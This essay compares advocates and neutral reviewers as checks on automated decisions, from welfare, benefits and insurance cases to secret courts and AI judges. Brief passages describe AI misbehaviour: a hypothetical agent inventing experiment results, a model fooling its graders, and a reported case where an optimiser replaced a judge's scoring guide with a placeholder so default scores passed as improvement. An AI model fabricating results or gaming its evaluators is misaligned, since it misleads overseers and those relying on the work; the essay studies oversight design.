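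The French complaint took longer. It passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam, and the regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. It says that a person was always involved in permanent deactivations and that it ended the practices at issue years ago.

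The European Data Protection Board also says that Uber has stopped the violations, so the fine can't have caused it to stop. The lawsuits and the complaint may have persuaded Uber to change its procedures, but the public accounts of the case don't establish this. The appeal court and the regulator found that Uber had made its decisions unlawfully, but they did not set out to decide which drivers had committed fraud, so their findings don't show how many of the decisions were wrong.

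### Do advocates find more errors?

It is tempting to conclude from these cases that advocates find more. The table compares when each side first objected.

| System | Advocates | Neutral people or bodies | What ended the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Public criticism by early 2017, court case in 2019 | Legal advice in 2014, tribunal from 2016 | Test cases and the Solicitor-General's advice, 2019 |
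| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014 | Palmen and the National Ombudsman, 2017 | Pressure from press and parliament, and the Council of State's reversal, 2019 |
| Arkansas home care | 2016 | No finding before the lawsuits | Court order, 2018 |
| Uber | 2020 | Appeal court, 2023 | Uber changed its procedures, date unclear |

Advocates found the error first in three of the four cases, but neutral people recognised it more often than the outcomes suggest. Carney, Palmen and the Dutch Ombudsman all found it, and officials ignored them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's staff saw it and left it out of their report. The Council of State and the first Amsterdam court got the main question wrong, even though lawyers had already put the parents' and drivers' arguments to them. The neutral investigators mostly lacked the power to make an agency act, or the will to use the powers they had.

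Advocates lacked that power too, but they had the advantage of choosing where to take a complaint next. When Centrelink cancelled Masterton's debt, Legal Aid found another client, whereas Carney could only wait for the next appeal. Advocates still needed courts to question witnesses in Arkansas and a regulator to investigate Uber's treatment of the French drivers. The Dutch parents also needed journalists and members of parliament, because the courts had turned them down.

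My choice of cases also favours advocates, as almost any list of famous failures would. A system becomes a scandal only if it harms people for a long time, which usually means that its neutral reviewers failed. Suppose 100 agencies adopt faulty systems. Neutral reviewers catch 60 of the faults early, and the agencies fix them without publicity. Advocates expose another 20 after years of harm, and nobody finds the last 20. Someone who studied only the 20 scandals would credit advocates with every discovery, although neutral reviewers caught three times as many faults.

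Robodebt nearly misled people in this way. The tribunal's first-tier rulings were unpublished, and without the Royal Commission the public would know much less about how often tribunal members had rejected averaging. Legal Aid would then seem to have discovered a fault that neutral people had been identifying for years.

Scandals leave out some of the advocates' record too. If Legal Aid had stopped after Masterton's case, its success would have been one cancelled debt that nobody else heard about. People also forget lawsuits against systems that worked properly, so we can learn almost nothing from famous cases about how many false alarms advocates raise. All four systems took money, care or work from people who knew they had lost it. People who receive too much have little reason to complain, so a system that overpaid people on the same scale might never cause a scandal.

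In some cases, neutral investigators found the error first. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), studied software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that correcting the bias would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

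An advocate probably could not have found that fault, because the patients whom the software passed over got no letter and had no lost benefit to complain about, and any one patient's score could look reasonable. The researchers found the pattern by comparing thousands of patients' scores with their medical records. González Pérez could see a pattern from her office because the tax authority had cut off her clients at the same time and they knew it.

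In April 2021 Rotterdam's independent audit office warned that a model the city used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate could produce biased results. The city stopped using the model later that year. The magazine WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, made the case famous in 2023 by publishing a detailed reconstruction of the model. Someone who knew only the magazine article might credit the journalists with finding the fault.

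Neither these two examples nor the four scandals are a random sample. The two examples show that neutral investigators can be the first to find errors, but not how often they are. To measure that, researchers would have to start from a list of systems compiled before the faults were known, such as a public register of government algorithms. They could then record who first reported each fault, how long the agency took to fix it, and how many of the objections were mistaken.

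## Who gets an advocate, and whom the advocate cannot speak for

Advocates mostly learn about faulty systems from people who come to them for help, as the Dutch parents came to Eva González Pérez. But most people who receive an adverse decision neither seek help nor challenge it themselves. Some of the fullest figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of people on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and some disabled people. These plans require the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before many expensive kinds of care. Insurers increasingly use AI to review requests for approval, though the published figures don't show which refusals it influenced.

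### Refusals that nobody appeals

In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers ruled on 52.8 million prior authorization requests and refused 4.1 million of them in whole or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those. That is about 470,000 appeals, 380,000 reversals and 3.6 million refusals that nobody challenged.

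KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers refused 12 per cent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. That success rate is lower than the earlier figure, but it may not reflect a real fall, because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received and KFF weighted their percentages by enrolment.

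If four in five of the unchallenged refusals in 2024 were also wrong, insurers wrongly refused care about 2.9 million times without anyone objecting. But people probably appeal more often when they have a strong case. A reversed refusal may also have been reasonable at the time, if the doctor sent a missing document only later. And KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that insurers have a reason to give in. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a loss there hurts the plan's public rating.

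Success rates also vary widely by type of care. The table shows the US health department inspector general's findings on care after a hospital stay.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |

Across the three kinds of care, people won less often where they appealed more often. We would expect this if people with the strongest cases appeal first, but three kinds of care are too few to show it. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the inspector general's report on skilled nursing, says the 95 per cent rate raises concerns about the refusals nobody appealed. The rate is a good reason to examine those refusals, but it doesn't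 show how many were wrong.

A neutral reviewer can find out how often requests are wrongly refused by checking files chosen at random. For HHS OIG's 2022 report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, experts reviewed 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and physicians also examined the medical records in some cases. From this sample, HHS OIG estimated that 13 per cent of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

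KFF's figures for the same year let us estimate how many unchallenged refusals were wrong. People appealed 7.5 of every 100 refusals in 2019, and 13 of every 100 were wrong by Medicare's rules. If every appealed refusal was wrong, so were 5.5 of the 92.5 that went unchallenged, or about 6 per cent. If no appealed refusal was wrong, all 13 errors were among the unchallenged 92.5, or about 14 per cent. The true share should lie between those limits, allowing for sampling error, whereas more than 80 per cent of that year's appeals succeeded.

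At the 2024 volume, 6 to 14 per cent would mean roughly 220,000 to 510,000 wrong refusals that nobody appealed. The rates may have changed since 2019, but on this estimate appeals miss about as many people as they help. Lawyers could not have worked this out from their own clients, who are self-selected.

Someone who would probably win an appeal can still have sensible reasons not to file one. According to the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, people who appealed a skilled nursing refusal waited around six days for a decision, and 17 per cent waited ten days or more. Many Medicare Advantage patients owe a daily charge while they stay in hospital. Other patients may be too ill to appeal or have nobody to do it for them. Insurers refused 40 per cent of skilled nursing requests from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent from everyone else.

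The automatic independent review may help people who appeal even when it never takes place. The inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers look at appeals more carefully because they expect someone else to check. Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplace have no such review, and insurers there reversed 47 per cent and 43 per cent of appealed refusals, respectively. The three programmes serve different patients, so the difference in reversal rates may have other causes. The review also starts only if somebody makes the first appeal.

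### What a representative changes

Comparing people who have lawyers with people who don't is a poor way to measure what lawyers achieve, because someone with a strong case or a lot of energy is more likely to find one. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, avoided this problem by randomizing offers of help. They worked with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, whose law students represent people in disputes over unemployment benefits. The study covered 207 people who phoned the Bureau between 2008 and 2010, and the Bureau offered to represent 78 of them.

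People with an offer won 76 per cent of their cases and people without one won 72 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offer slowed cases down, to an average of 53.1 days from the first interview to the judge's decision, compared with 37.3 days without one. Officials had wrongly refused benefits to roughly a third of the Bureau's clients, who would eventually win, so the delay probably left many of them without money for longer. When officials had wrongly granted benefits, the state also kept paying for longer.

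The study provides less evidence about the effect of having a representative than about the effect of being offered one, because about 39 per cent of the people without an offer found help elsewhere and a few of those with an offer went unrepresented. Greiner and Pattanayak's estimate of the effect of having a representative ranged from 14 percentage points worse to 23 points better, a range they called useless.

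They suspect that the Bureau was mostly helping people who would have won anyway. Of the callers who were appealing a refusal and received no offer from the Bureau, 65 per cent won, compared with 47 per cent of all such claimants in Massachusetts. Finding and phoning a legal aid office takes some persistence, which probably helps at a hearing too. If so, a service that waits for calls will tend to miss the people who need it most, much as insurers' appeals do.

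Representatives may also have had less to do because officials had already collected documents and the judges questioned witnesses themselves. A lawyer may matter more in a courtroom where people have to make their own case. LegalAidResearch summarises another randomised study, in a Massachusetts district court, in which tenants facing eviction did better with an offer of full representation than with limited help. Offering full representation did not add to the court's burden.

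The quality of the advocate can matter a great deal. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) studied murder cases in Philadelphia, where public defenders took every fifth defendant who could not afford a lawyer and judges appointed private lawyers for the others. The main sample had 3,412 defendants, according to another report on the same research, *Measuring the Effect of Defense Counsel on Homicide Case Outcomes* (2012). Compared with the appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19 per cent, the chance of a life sentence by 62 per cent and the expected time in prison by 24 per cent. The total number of charges on which defendants were convicted did not differ, which suggests that the gains came on the most serious charges.

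Everyone in that study had a lawyer, so it compared two ways of providing one. The public defenders worked in pairs on a salary, with investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses. The private lawyers had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert. Anderson and Heaton's interviews also pointed to conflicts of interest, poor pay and isolation as reasons the private lawyers prepared less thoroughly.

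Fewer convictions are good for defendants, but they don't necessarily mean the verdicts are more accurate. Suppose courts convict 50 in 100 of the private lawyers' clients of murder and 40 in 100 of the public defenders' clients. Because the office takes cases in rotation, both groups should contain about the same share of guilty people. If that share is 50 in 100, at least 10 of the public defenders' clients wrongly escaped a murder conviction. If it is 40 in 100, the courts wrongly convicted at least 10 of the private lawyers' clients. Whatever the share, the two groups' wrong verdicts per 100 clients must add up to at least 10. The study is strong evidence that courts make mistakes, but it can't show which group had more of them.

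*Legal Representation in Disability Claims* (2022), by Hilary Hoynes, Nicole Maestas and Alexander Strand, came closer to measuring accuracy, using US Social Security records. It found that having a representative from the initial application led to earlier awards for people who would otherwise have won only on appeal, discouraged appeals that would have failed, and shortened the whole process by nearly a year. It found no detectable change in who eventually received benefits. Representatives were not assigned at random, so these findings depend on the statistical methods used to separate their effect from differences between claimants.

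If the final decisions were mostly right, representatives helped the agency reach the right answer sooner, making its first-stage decisions more accurate. This is compatible with the delay in Massachusetts, where help arrived only after someone had appealed. But the way disability representatives are paid gives them little reason to help at the first stage. They usually receive a share of the benefits that built up while the claimant waited, up to a limit, so an early award can mean a smaller fee.

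### What an advocate needs to contest software

Philadelphia's public defenders could pay for experts, which is especially important when the evidence comes from software. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping programs on DNA samples that are too mixed or degraded for an analyst to interpret by eye. The program calculates how much more likely the sample would be if the defendant had contributed to it than if an unknown person had. The analyst must first enter how many people she thinks contributed. A defence lawyer may want to know how the result would change if the analyst entered four people instead of three, but to find out she needs access to the program and someone who can run it.

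Facial recognition software may never come up in court. A police officer can edit a photograph before searching with it, then choose a likely match from the list the program returns. Many departments treat the match as a lead rather than as evidence, so the software can affect whom the police investigate without the prosecution ever having to defend its accuracy.

The public defence workers whom Jin and Salehi interviewed said that experts not only testify but also tell defenders which documents to request, help them build an argument and explain to judges and jurors why a flaw matters. Defenders also described judges and jurors who accepted software results uncritically, and even a well-founded objection will fail if the judge assumes that the program must be right.

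Time is often the scarcest resource. Jin and Salehi cite a survey in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 400 misdemeanours or 150 felonies per lawyer per year. Even at that maximum, a lawyer who works 2,000 hours a year has only five hours for each misdemeanour or about thirteen for each felony. Some lawyers in New Orleans had about seven minutes per client. A defender with so little time can't study a DNA program, and she may have to accept a plea bargain before anyone else has studied it.

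*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), by Rediet Abebe, Jin and colleagues, proposes a more standard way to test such programs. The defence would test the software under conditions that resemble the case, borrowing methods that researchers use to find where machine-learning models fail. In an invented example, a DNA program gets 28 of 1,000 test samples wrong, an error rate of 2.8 per cent. But 20 of those samples contain degraded DNA from five people, like the sample in the case, and the program gets 8 of them wrong, or 40 per cent. An evaluation that gives only the average would hide the higher error rate for this defendant's kind of sample.

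An advocate who can choose the test conditions can also mistake chance results for real failures. Suppose a program is wrong 3 per cent of the time under every condition. If the defence tests it under 100 conditions, with 20 samples for each, about two conditions will show three or more errors by chance, an apparent error rate of at least 15 per cent. Courts could prevent much of this by making the defence name the relevant conditions before it sees any results.

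A neutral laboratory would have less reason than a defender to search for a misleading failure. Every court could use its findings, so each defender would not have to find and pay an expert to repeat the same work. But it might test only common kinds of sample, and the defender knows what is unusual about her client's. Jin and Salehi recommend involving public defenders in the design of these evaluations, though they would need time for that too.

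### When clients want opposite things

Even a well-funded advocate needs to know whom she is acting for. Some US counties use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which calls to a child-protection hotline to investigate. An advocate for a parent who wants no investigation could argue that the score is too high. An advocate for the child would have a harder time deciding what to argue, because the child needs an investigation if she is in danger but is better off without one if she is safe at home, and a baby can't say which is true.

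US courts often appoint a guardian ad litem to represent what she believes are the child's best interests, even if an older child wants something else. She has to investigate like a neutral reviewer before she can decide what to argue as an advocate. But she usually gets involved only after a case reaches court. When a low score leads staff to dismiss a call, there is no hearing, and the child may never learn that anyone phoned.

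Suppose a county receives 1,000 calls, investigates 300 and dismisses 700. It investigates 200 families needlessly, and it dismisses calls about 35 children in danger. Parents' advocates could expose all 200 needless investigations, but they have no reason to look for the 35 children. If the county responded to the advocates' complaints by lowering every score, it would probably leave more children in danger. A neutral reviewer who followed up a random 100 of the dismissed calls would find about five children in danger. She would have to visit families or wait for later reports of harm, so the review would be intrusive or slow.

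Affected people's interests conflict in a different way on a waiting list. Suppose a city has ten flats and uses a program to rank 100 applicants by need. An advocate shows that the program ignored her client's disability, and the client moves from eleventh place to tenth. The person who was tenth loses a flat without taking part in the case. The city could give that person an advocate too, but then everyone near the cut-off would need one, and there would still be only ten flats.

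If every applicant had an equally good advocate, the ranking would probably improve, because each advocate would correct the mistakes that lowered her client's score. Mistakes that raised a score would mostly remain, because privacy rules would usually stop rival advocates from seeing the file. If only some applicants had advocates, the others would also drop in the ranking because of mistakes nobody had looked for.

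A neutral reviewer could correct errors in both directions, rerun the ranking and show who would gain and lose. She would be less useful in a dispute about the rule itself. She can calculate what would happen if a transplant list gave more weight to a patient's age, but she can't determine from the facts alone whether age should count. An advocate for younger patients can argue that the rule is unfair to them, as long as someone also speaks for the older ones.

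### Small harms to millions of people

Sometimes the affected people agree, but none of them has enough at stake to act. Suppose a billing program overcharges 5 million customers by $2 each. No customer would hire a lawyer over $2, but a court can appoint one lawyer as the advocate for the whole group in a class action, and she can take a share of the $10 million.

Nobody in the group has much reason to supervise her. Suppose she receives a quarter of whatever the customers win. The company offers $4 million, which would give her $1 million and the customers $3 million. A trial would cost her another $500,000 and have a 50 per cent chance of winning the full $10 million. On average, the trial would bring the customers $3.75 million but leave her only $750,000 after costs, so accepting the offer would be better for her and worse for them.

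US courts have to approve such settlements, but by then the lawyer and the company both want approval. Unless a customer objects, the judge hears arguments for only one answer, as in a consultancy. The court could appoint someone neutral to estimate what the claim is worth, or a second advocate to argue against the settlement.

A neutral reviewer with the company's records would also be better able to find the fault. A $2 error is easy to overlook on one bill but stands out in an average over millions of them. The reviewer might discover that the program had undercharged another 5 million people by the same amount, so the company had gained nothing. That wouldn't excuse the overcharging, but it would matter to anyone deciding how to fix the program. The lawyer for the overcharged customers would have no reason to mention it.

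Many small harms are also hard to value in money, such as a benefits website that wastes an hour of everyone's time. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) recommends giving benefits recipients a real say in whether agencies adopt AI systems and how agencies design and oversee them. De Liban is the lawyer who challenged the Arkansas home-care formula. Consulting recipients could reveal problems that nobody would appeal. But people with time to attend meetings may differ from those without it, just as the Harvard Bureau's callers seem to have differed from other claimants.

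### Misbehaviour without a known victim

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to run 100 experiments, and the agent invents the results of five. The company may be pleased with the results. Anyone else who relies on the invented ones will lose time or money, but nobody can yet say who those people will be, so there is no one to complain and an advocate has no obvious client.

Courts sometimes appoint people to represent those who can't be identified, such as a guardian for the unborn beneficiaries of a trust. The guardian has a side to argue, because the beneficiaries will want as much of the money as possible. Future readers of research, however, want false results removed and true ones kept. A loyal advocate for them would have to act as a neutral reviewer, looking for evidence on both sides and reporting it honestly.

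The company could instead appoint an attacker, such as a critic model, to argue that each result is false. But if a persuasive attacker got true results withdrawn, there would be no client to complain.

A neutral reviewer could compare the reported results with the agent's logs and repeat some of the experiments. If she repeated 10 of the 100, chosen at random, she would have a 42 per cent chance of including at least one invented result, and repeating 30 would raise that to 84 per cent. But an agent could still pass if it guessed accurately enough what a real experiment would find. To catch that, she would need evidence that the agent had run the experiment.

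## Combining the two roles: a worked comparison

A neutral reviewer can check cases that nobody complains about, while an advocate tends to keep looking when a case seems weak. Institutions can use both, and a simple formula helps to compare the ways of doing so:

errors caught = *W* × *s* × *f* × *a*

*W* is the number of wrong decisions, *s* is the share of them that an overseer reviews, *f* is the chance that she finds the error in a case she reviews, and *a* is the chance that the judge accepts her objection. Wrong reversals have a matching formula:

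wrong reversals = *R* × *t* × *o* × *b*

Here *R* is the number of right decisions, *t* is the share of them she reviews, *o* is the chance she objects to one, and *b* is the chance the judge believes her.

Because the factors multiply, improving the smallest one usually helps most. If overseers review 20 per cent of wrong decisions, find 80 per cent of the errors in them and persuade the judge 90 per cent of the time, they catch 14.4 per cent of all errors. Reviewing twice as many of the wrong decisions would raise that to 28.8 per cent, while a judge who accepted every sound objection would raise it only to 16 per cent.

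### Four arrangements

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. All the rates in this example are invented.

In the first arrangement, a neutral reviewer reads every file and decides each case herself. She corrects 40 per cent of the wrong decisions and overturns 2 per cent of the right ones.

The other three arrangements use advocates and a separate judge. The advocates find 80 per cent of the errors in the cases they take, but they also object to 40 per cent of the right decisions. The judge accepts 90 per cent of sound objections and 10 per cent of unsound ones. The arrangements differ in who gets an advocate:

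- **On request.** 20 per cent of the people with wrong decisions ask for an advocate, and so do 5 per cent of the others.
- **Everyone.** All 10,000 people get one.
- **After a screen.** A neutral reviewer reads every file and sends 1,000 suspicious ones to advocates. Of these, 350 are wrong and 650 are right.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Wrong reversals | Hearings | Wrong decisions at the end |
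|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Neutral reviewer alone | 200 | 190 | 0 | 490 |
| Advocate on request | 72 | 19 | 270 | 447 |
| Advocate for everyone | 360 | 380 | 4,200 | 520 |
| Neutral screen, then advocates | 252 | 26 | 540 | 274 |

The neutral reviewer barely reduces the total number of wrong decisions, because she also overturns 2 per cent of the 9,500 right ones. Giving everyone an advocate catches the most errors but leaves more wrong decisions than having no review.

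The screen does best because it raises the share of advocates' cases that are wrong from 5 to 35 per cent. As a result, more than half of their objections are sound, compared with fewer than one in ten without the screen.

The example assumes that the reviewer can flag 70 per cent of wrong decisions but correct only 40 per cent alone. This is plausible because suspecting an error takes less evidence than proving one. Even if the screen flagged only 200 wrong decisions along with the same 650 right ones, it would still do better, leaving 382 wrong decisions at the end.

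A screen is useless, however, if it flags correct and wrong decisions at the same rate. The 1,000 files would then be equivalent to a random sample. Fifty of the decisions would be wrong, and the advocates would catch 36 of those but wrongly reverse 38 correct decisions. This could happen if the model has learned to fool its graders and the reviewer is easy to fool in the same way.

One safeguard is to let people ask for an advocate after the screen has passed their case. With the working screen, this is barely worthwhile: it catches about 22 more errors but causes 18 wrong reversals and requires 201 hearings. With the useless screen, it catches about 65 more errors and causes 17 wrong reversals. The safeguard is therefore useful mainly in case the screen fails, and it helps only people who know that a decision has harmed them.

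Real rates could be very different. Only about one in nine Medicare Advantage refusals led to an appeal in 2024, and AI code reviewers' false alarm rates have varied more than tenfold.

### If the judge believes more false alarms

If the judge accepts 30 per cent of unsound objections instead of 10 per cent, the neutral reviewer's results stay the same, because that reviewer decides alone, but wrong reversals triple in the other three arrangements. The last column of the table weights each miss five times as heavily as a wrong reversal.

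| Arrangement | Wrong reversals | Wrong decisions at the end | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reviewer alone | 190 → 190 | 490 → 490 | 1,690 → 1,690 |
| Advocate on request | 19 → 57 | 447 → 485 | 2,159 → 2,197 |
| Advocate for everyone | 380 → 1,140 | 520 → 1,280 | 1,080 → 1,840 |
| Neutral screen, then advocates | 26 → 78 | 274 → 326 | 1,266 → 1,318 |

If both kinds of mistake count equally, the order stays the same, with the screen best and advocates for everyone worst, though by a much wider margin. The order changes for someone who cares five times as much about misses. Giving everyone an advocate is her best option with the careful judge, but it falls to third with the more credulous one, behind the screen and the neutral reviewer.

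With the careful judge, giving everyone an advocate beats the screen if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a wrong reversal. With the credulous judge, a miss has to be almost ten times as bad. An agency that wants to provide advocates widely should therefore first find out how often its judges believe false alarms.

### A judge with three hats

When the US Social Security Administration denies someone disability benefits, that person can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. In *Salling v. Bowen* (1986), a federal district court in Virginia described this judge as wearing "three hats". The judge questions the claimant on the government's behalf, helps the claimant develop the case, and then decides it.

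In October 1982 the agency began testing a different arrangement in five hearing offices. A government representative prepared each file and could recommend an award without a hearing if the evidence was clear. If the claimant had a representative, the government representative also took part in the hearing, and could later refer an award to the agency's Appeals Council for possible review. The same person therefore screened claims and acted as an advocate for one side.

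Bloch, Lubbers and Verkuil's report for the Social Security Advisory Board gives the agency's interim figures for 15,552 cases. Government representatives gathered evidence before the hearing in 60.7 per cent of cases, and judges did so in only 2 per cent. The representatives recommended full awards in 7 per cent of cases, and judges agreed with about nine in ten of those recommendations. The change clearly relieved judges of one of their three jobs.

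It is much harder to tell whether the decisions improved. Claimants with representatives won 57.6 per cent of decisions, compared with 49 per cent for those without, even though only the represented claimants faced a government representative. But lawyers tend to choose stronger cases, so the higher success rate doesn't show that the government representative's opposition was harmless. Hearings with representatives on both sides lasted 53 minutes on average, compared with 39 for claimants on their own.

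The Virginia court had a much lower opinion of the trial. Claimants' lawyers in the area around Kingsport, Tennessee, one of the five offices, said that government representatives left weak claims alone and ordered new medical examinations when a claim was strong. Lind and colleagues' student advocates also searched hardest when the evidence favoured the other side. The court found that representatives had failed to ask claimants' own doctors for evidence 90 per cent of the time. The agency reported that they asked those doctors in 47 per cent of cases, so the two figures can't both describe the trial as a whole.

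The court's best evidence concerned awards that representatives sent to the Appeals Council. By January 1985 the Kingsport office had counted 130 such referrals; 21 had led to a new hearing and 16 to a reversal. In several of the cases the court describes, a second judge granted benefits again about a year later. One claimant died of heart failure before the second hearing. These examples came from a document about particularly bad cases, but they show that a mistaken referral can do serious harm even if the claimant eventually wins.

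The evidence that the trial slowed everything down is weaker. Kingsport closed 1,570 claims in the first ten months of 1983, nearly as many as the 1,589 it closed in the same months of 1982. Its regional ranking for old cases fell sharply, but according to the court's own figures, the decline started in May 1982, before the trial began.

The court also argued that about half of claimants used to win, while representatives recommended awards for only one in ten, so they must be opposing 90 per cent of claimants with good cases. By those figures the share would be 80 per cent, and declining to recommend an award isn't the same as opposing it. Bloch and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the court assumed the earlier awards were all correct.

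In 1986 the agency redesigned the trial to compare the test offices with similar ones elsewhere and to review a sample of decisions, which could have provided much better evidence. But the redesign also sent each file to the government representative first, and the judge saw the file only when the case was ready for a hearing. The court objected to putting the file "in the hands of an advocate of the government", held that the trial violated claimants' right to due process, and stopped it that summer. The agency formally ended the trial in 1987, before an appeals court could hear the case.

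Bloch and colleagues think the ruling went too far, and the judges' own association was calling for a new trial by 2002. They would still prefer an official who helps complete the record without taking a side, partly because this would also benefit claimants without lawyers. They are also concerned about cost, because if hearings became adversarial, the government might have to pay the legal fees of claimants who won. They imagine 200,000 payments a year of $5,000 each, which would come to $1 billion, although they put the total at $100 million.

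Their proposal is closest to the neutral screen among the arrangements in the worked example. The trial isn't evidence against a neutral screen, because the official who prepared the files also represented one of the parties.

### Advocates who cannot consult their clients

British civil courts can hear evidence in secret when disclosing it would damage national security. Neither the person on the other side of the case nor her lawyers can see this evidence, so the court may appoint a **special advocate** to represent her interests. After reading the secret evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with her.

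This makes errors harder to find. Nicholas Bessey's family knew the facts but not the formula, whereas a special advocate can see the evidence but may not know what is wrong with it. If she reads that someone attended a meeting on a certain day, she can't ask him where he was.

The retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley reviewed the system's first five years in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He concluded that it had allowed courts to hear cases they otherwise could not have tried fairly, or at all. In one case, the claimant, CAAT, won in the Court of Appeal because secret material overcame the usual presumption that officials had acted properly. Under the older rules, the court would probably have excluded that material.

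Ouseley also found that the procedure made cases slower and more expensive. None of the claims for damages on his list had gone to trial, and many had ended in confidential settlements, so outsiders cannot tell how often the special advocates changed a result. He recommended letting special advocates take part in settlement talks, and he considered their lack of staff and facilities a serious defect.

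*Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024) reports that 25 special advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General in April 2024 that they would accept no new appointments until the government dealt with such defects. Angus McCullough, who wrote the article after more than 20 years as a special advocate, noted that pay rates had not changed since 2001.

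The UK Government's *The Government response to the independent report*, published that May, defended the procedure as a proper balance between open justice and national security. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) complained that the response rejected some important recommendations. By July, almost every special advocate on the official list had written to the Attorney General expressing disappointment, and McCullough and many colleagues were still refusing new work (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024).

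In the formula, these refusals lower the share of cases that an advocate reviews. If no special advocate will take a case, an advocate's chance of finding an error no longer matters. The excluded person can't make up for the advocate's absence because he isn't allowed to see the evidence.

### Outside lawyers for a secret court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may carry out certain kinds of secret surveillance. The target doesn't know about the application, so the judge normally hears only the government's side, as in a consultancy. The court can appoint an outside lawyer to assist it as an *amicus curiae*, or friend of the court. She has no client, so formally she is closer to a neutral reviewer than to an advocate for the target.

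The court must appoint an outside lawyer when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. It can also appoint one in any other case. The judge therefore decides which cases the lawyer sees, and the main test is whether the case raises a new legal question. An application with factual errors about a target but no new legal question may never reach the lawyer.

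The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports that the court received 352 applications in 2024. The court denied none in full and 15 in part, and it modified 72 orders. The surveillance courts appointed outside lawyers seven times that year. Even if each appointment concerned a different application, the lawyers took part in only 2 per cent of applications. They might still catch more than 2 per cent of errors if the court chose the cases where errors were most likely. But the figures don't show how many applications should have been denied.

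Two cases from 2025 show why individual outcomes don't settle the question either. The office of the US director of national intelligence (ODNI, 2025) reports that in January the court appointed an outside lawyer to address a new legal question about an FBI surveillance technique, then refused the FBI's application. In March the court approved the government's yearly certifications under Section 702, which covers surveillance of foreigners abroad, after appointing outside lawyers on related legal questions, as the ODNI (2025) announced in September. In both cases, the judge might have reached the same conclusion without the lawyers. To measure the lawyers' effect, a court could have judges record a provisional view before reading the lawyers' arguments.

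Congress made appointments the default for Section 702 certifications in April 2024. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but surveillance continues under a certification the court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

### Splitting an AI judge

Developers could divide an AI judge's work in a similar way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes AI judges that graded software too leniently. Rewriting their instructions helped only up to a point. In one early test, a model meant to improve the judge's instructions replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable scores, so the system gave every program a default 3 out of 5. These default scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's own ratings had been, so the system accepted the change as an improvement.

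Wahi proposes dividing the judge's work among four roles:

1. An **examiner** lists the facts about the program, such as which errors it handles and what its tests cover, but may not score it.
2. An **advocate** argues for the highest score those facts support.
3. A **challenger** argues that the program has serious faults.
4. An **adjudicator** checks the challenger's findings against the examiner's list, explains its reasoning and then gives the scores.

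Some verified faults automatically limit the score. For example, if the adjudicator confirms that a program has a critical resource leak, such as a failure to release memory, the program can score no more than 2 out of 5, both for robustness and overall. The adjudicator can reject the finding as false, but it can't accept it and then excuse the fault.

This should make the judge act on more of the sound objections. But if the judge wrongly confirms a fault, a program that deserved a 5 will get a 2 at most, so each mistake could do more damage. The net effect depends on how well the judge can check a claim, as in Elasky and colleagues' study.

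Nobody has tested the design, and Wahi makes no claims about its performance. It requires four model calls instead of one, and Wahi warns that the argument might make the adjudicator more confident but no more accurate. If all four roles use the same model, they may all miss the same faults. The adjudicator checks objections against the examiner's list, so a fault the examiner doesn't recognise may never affect the score, even if the challenger notices it.
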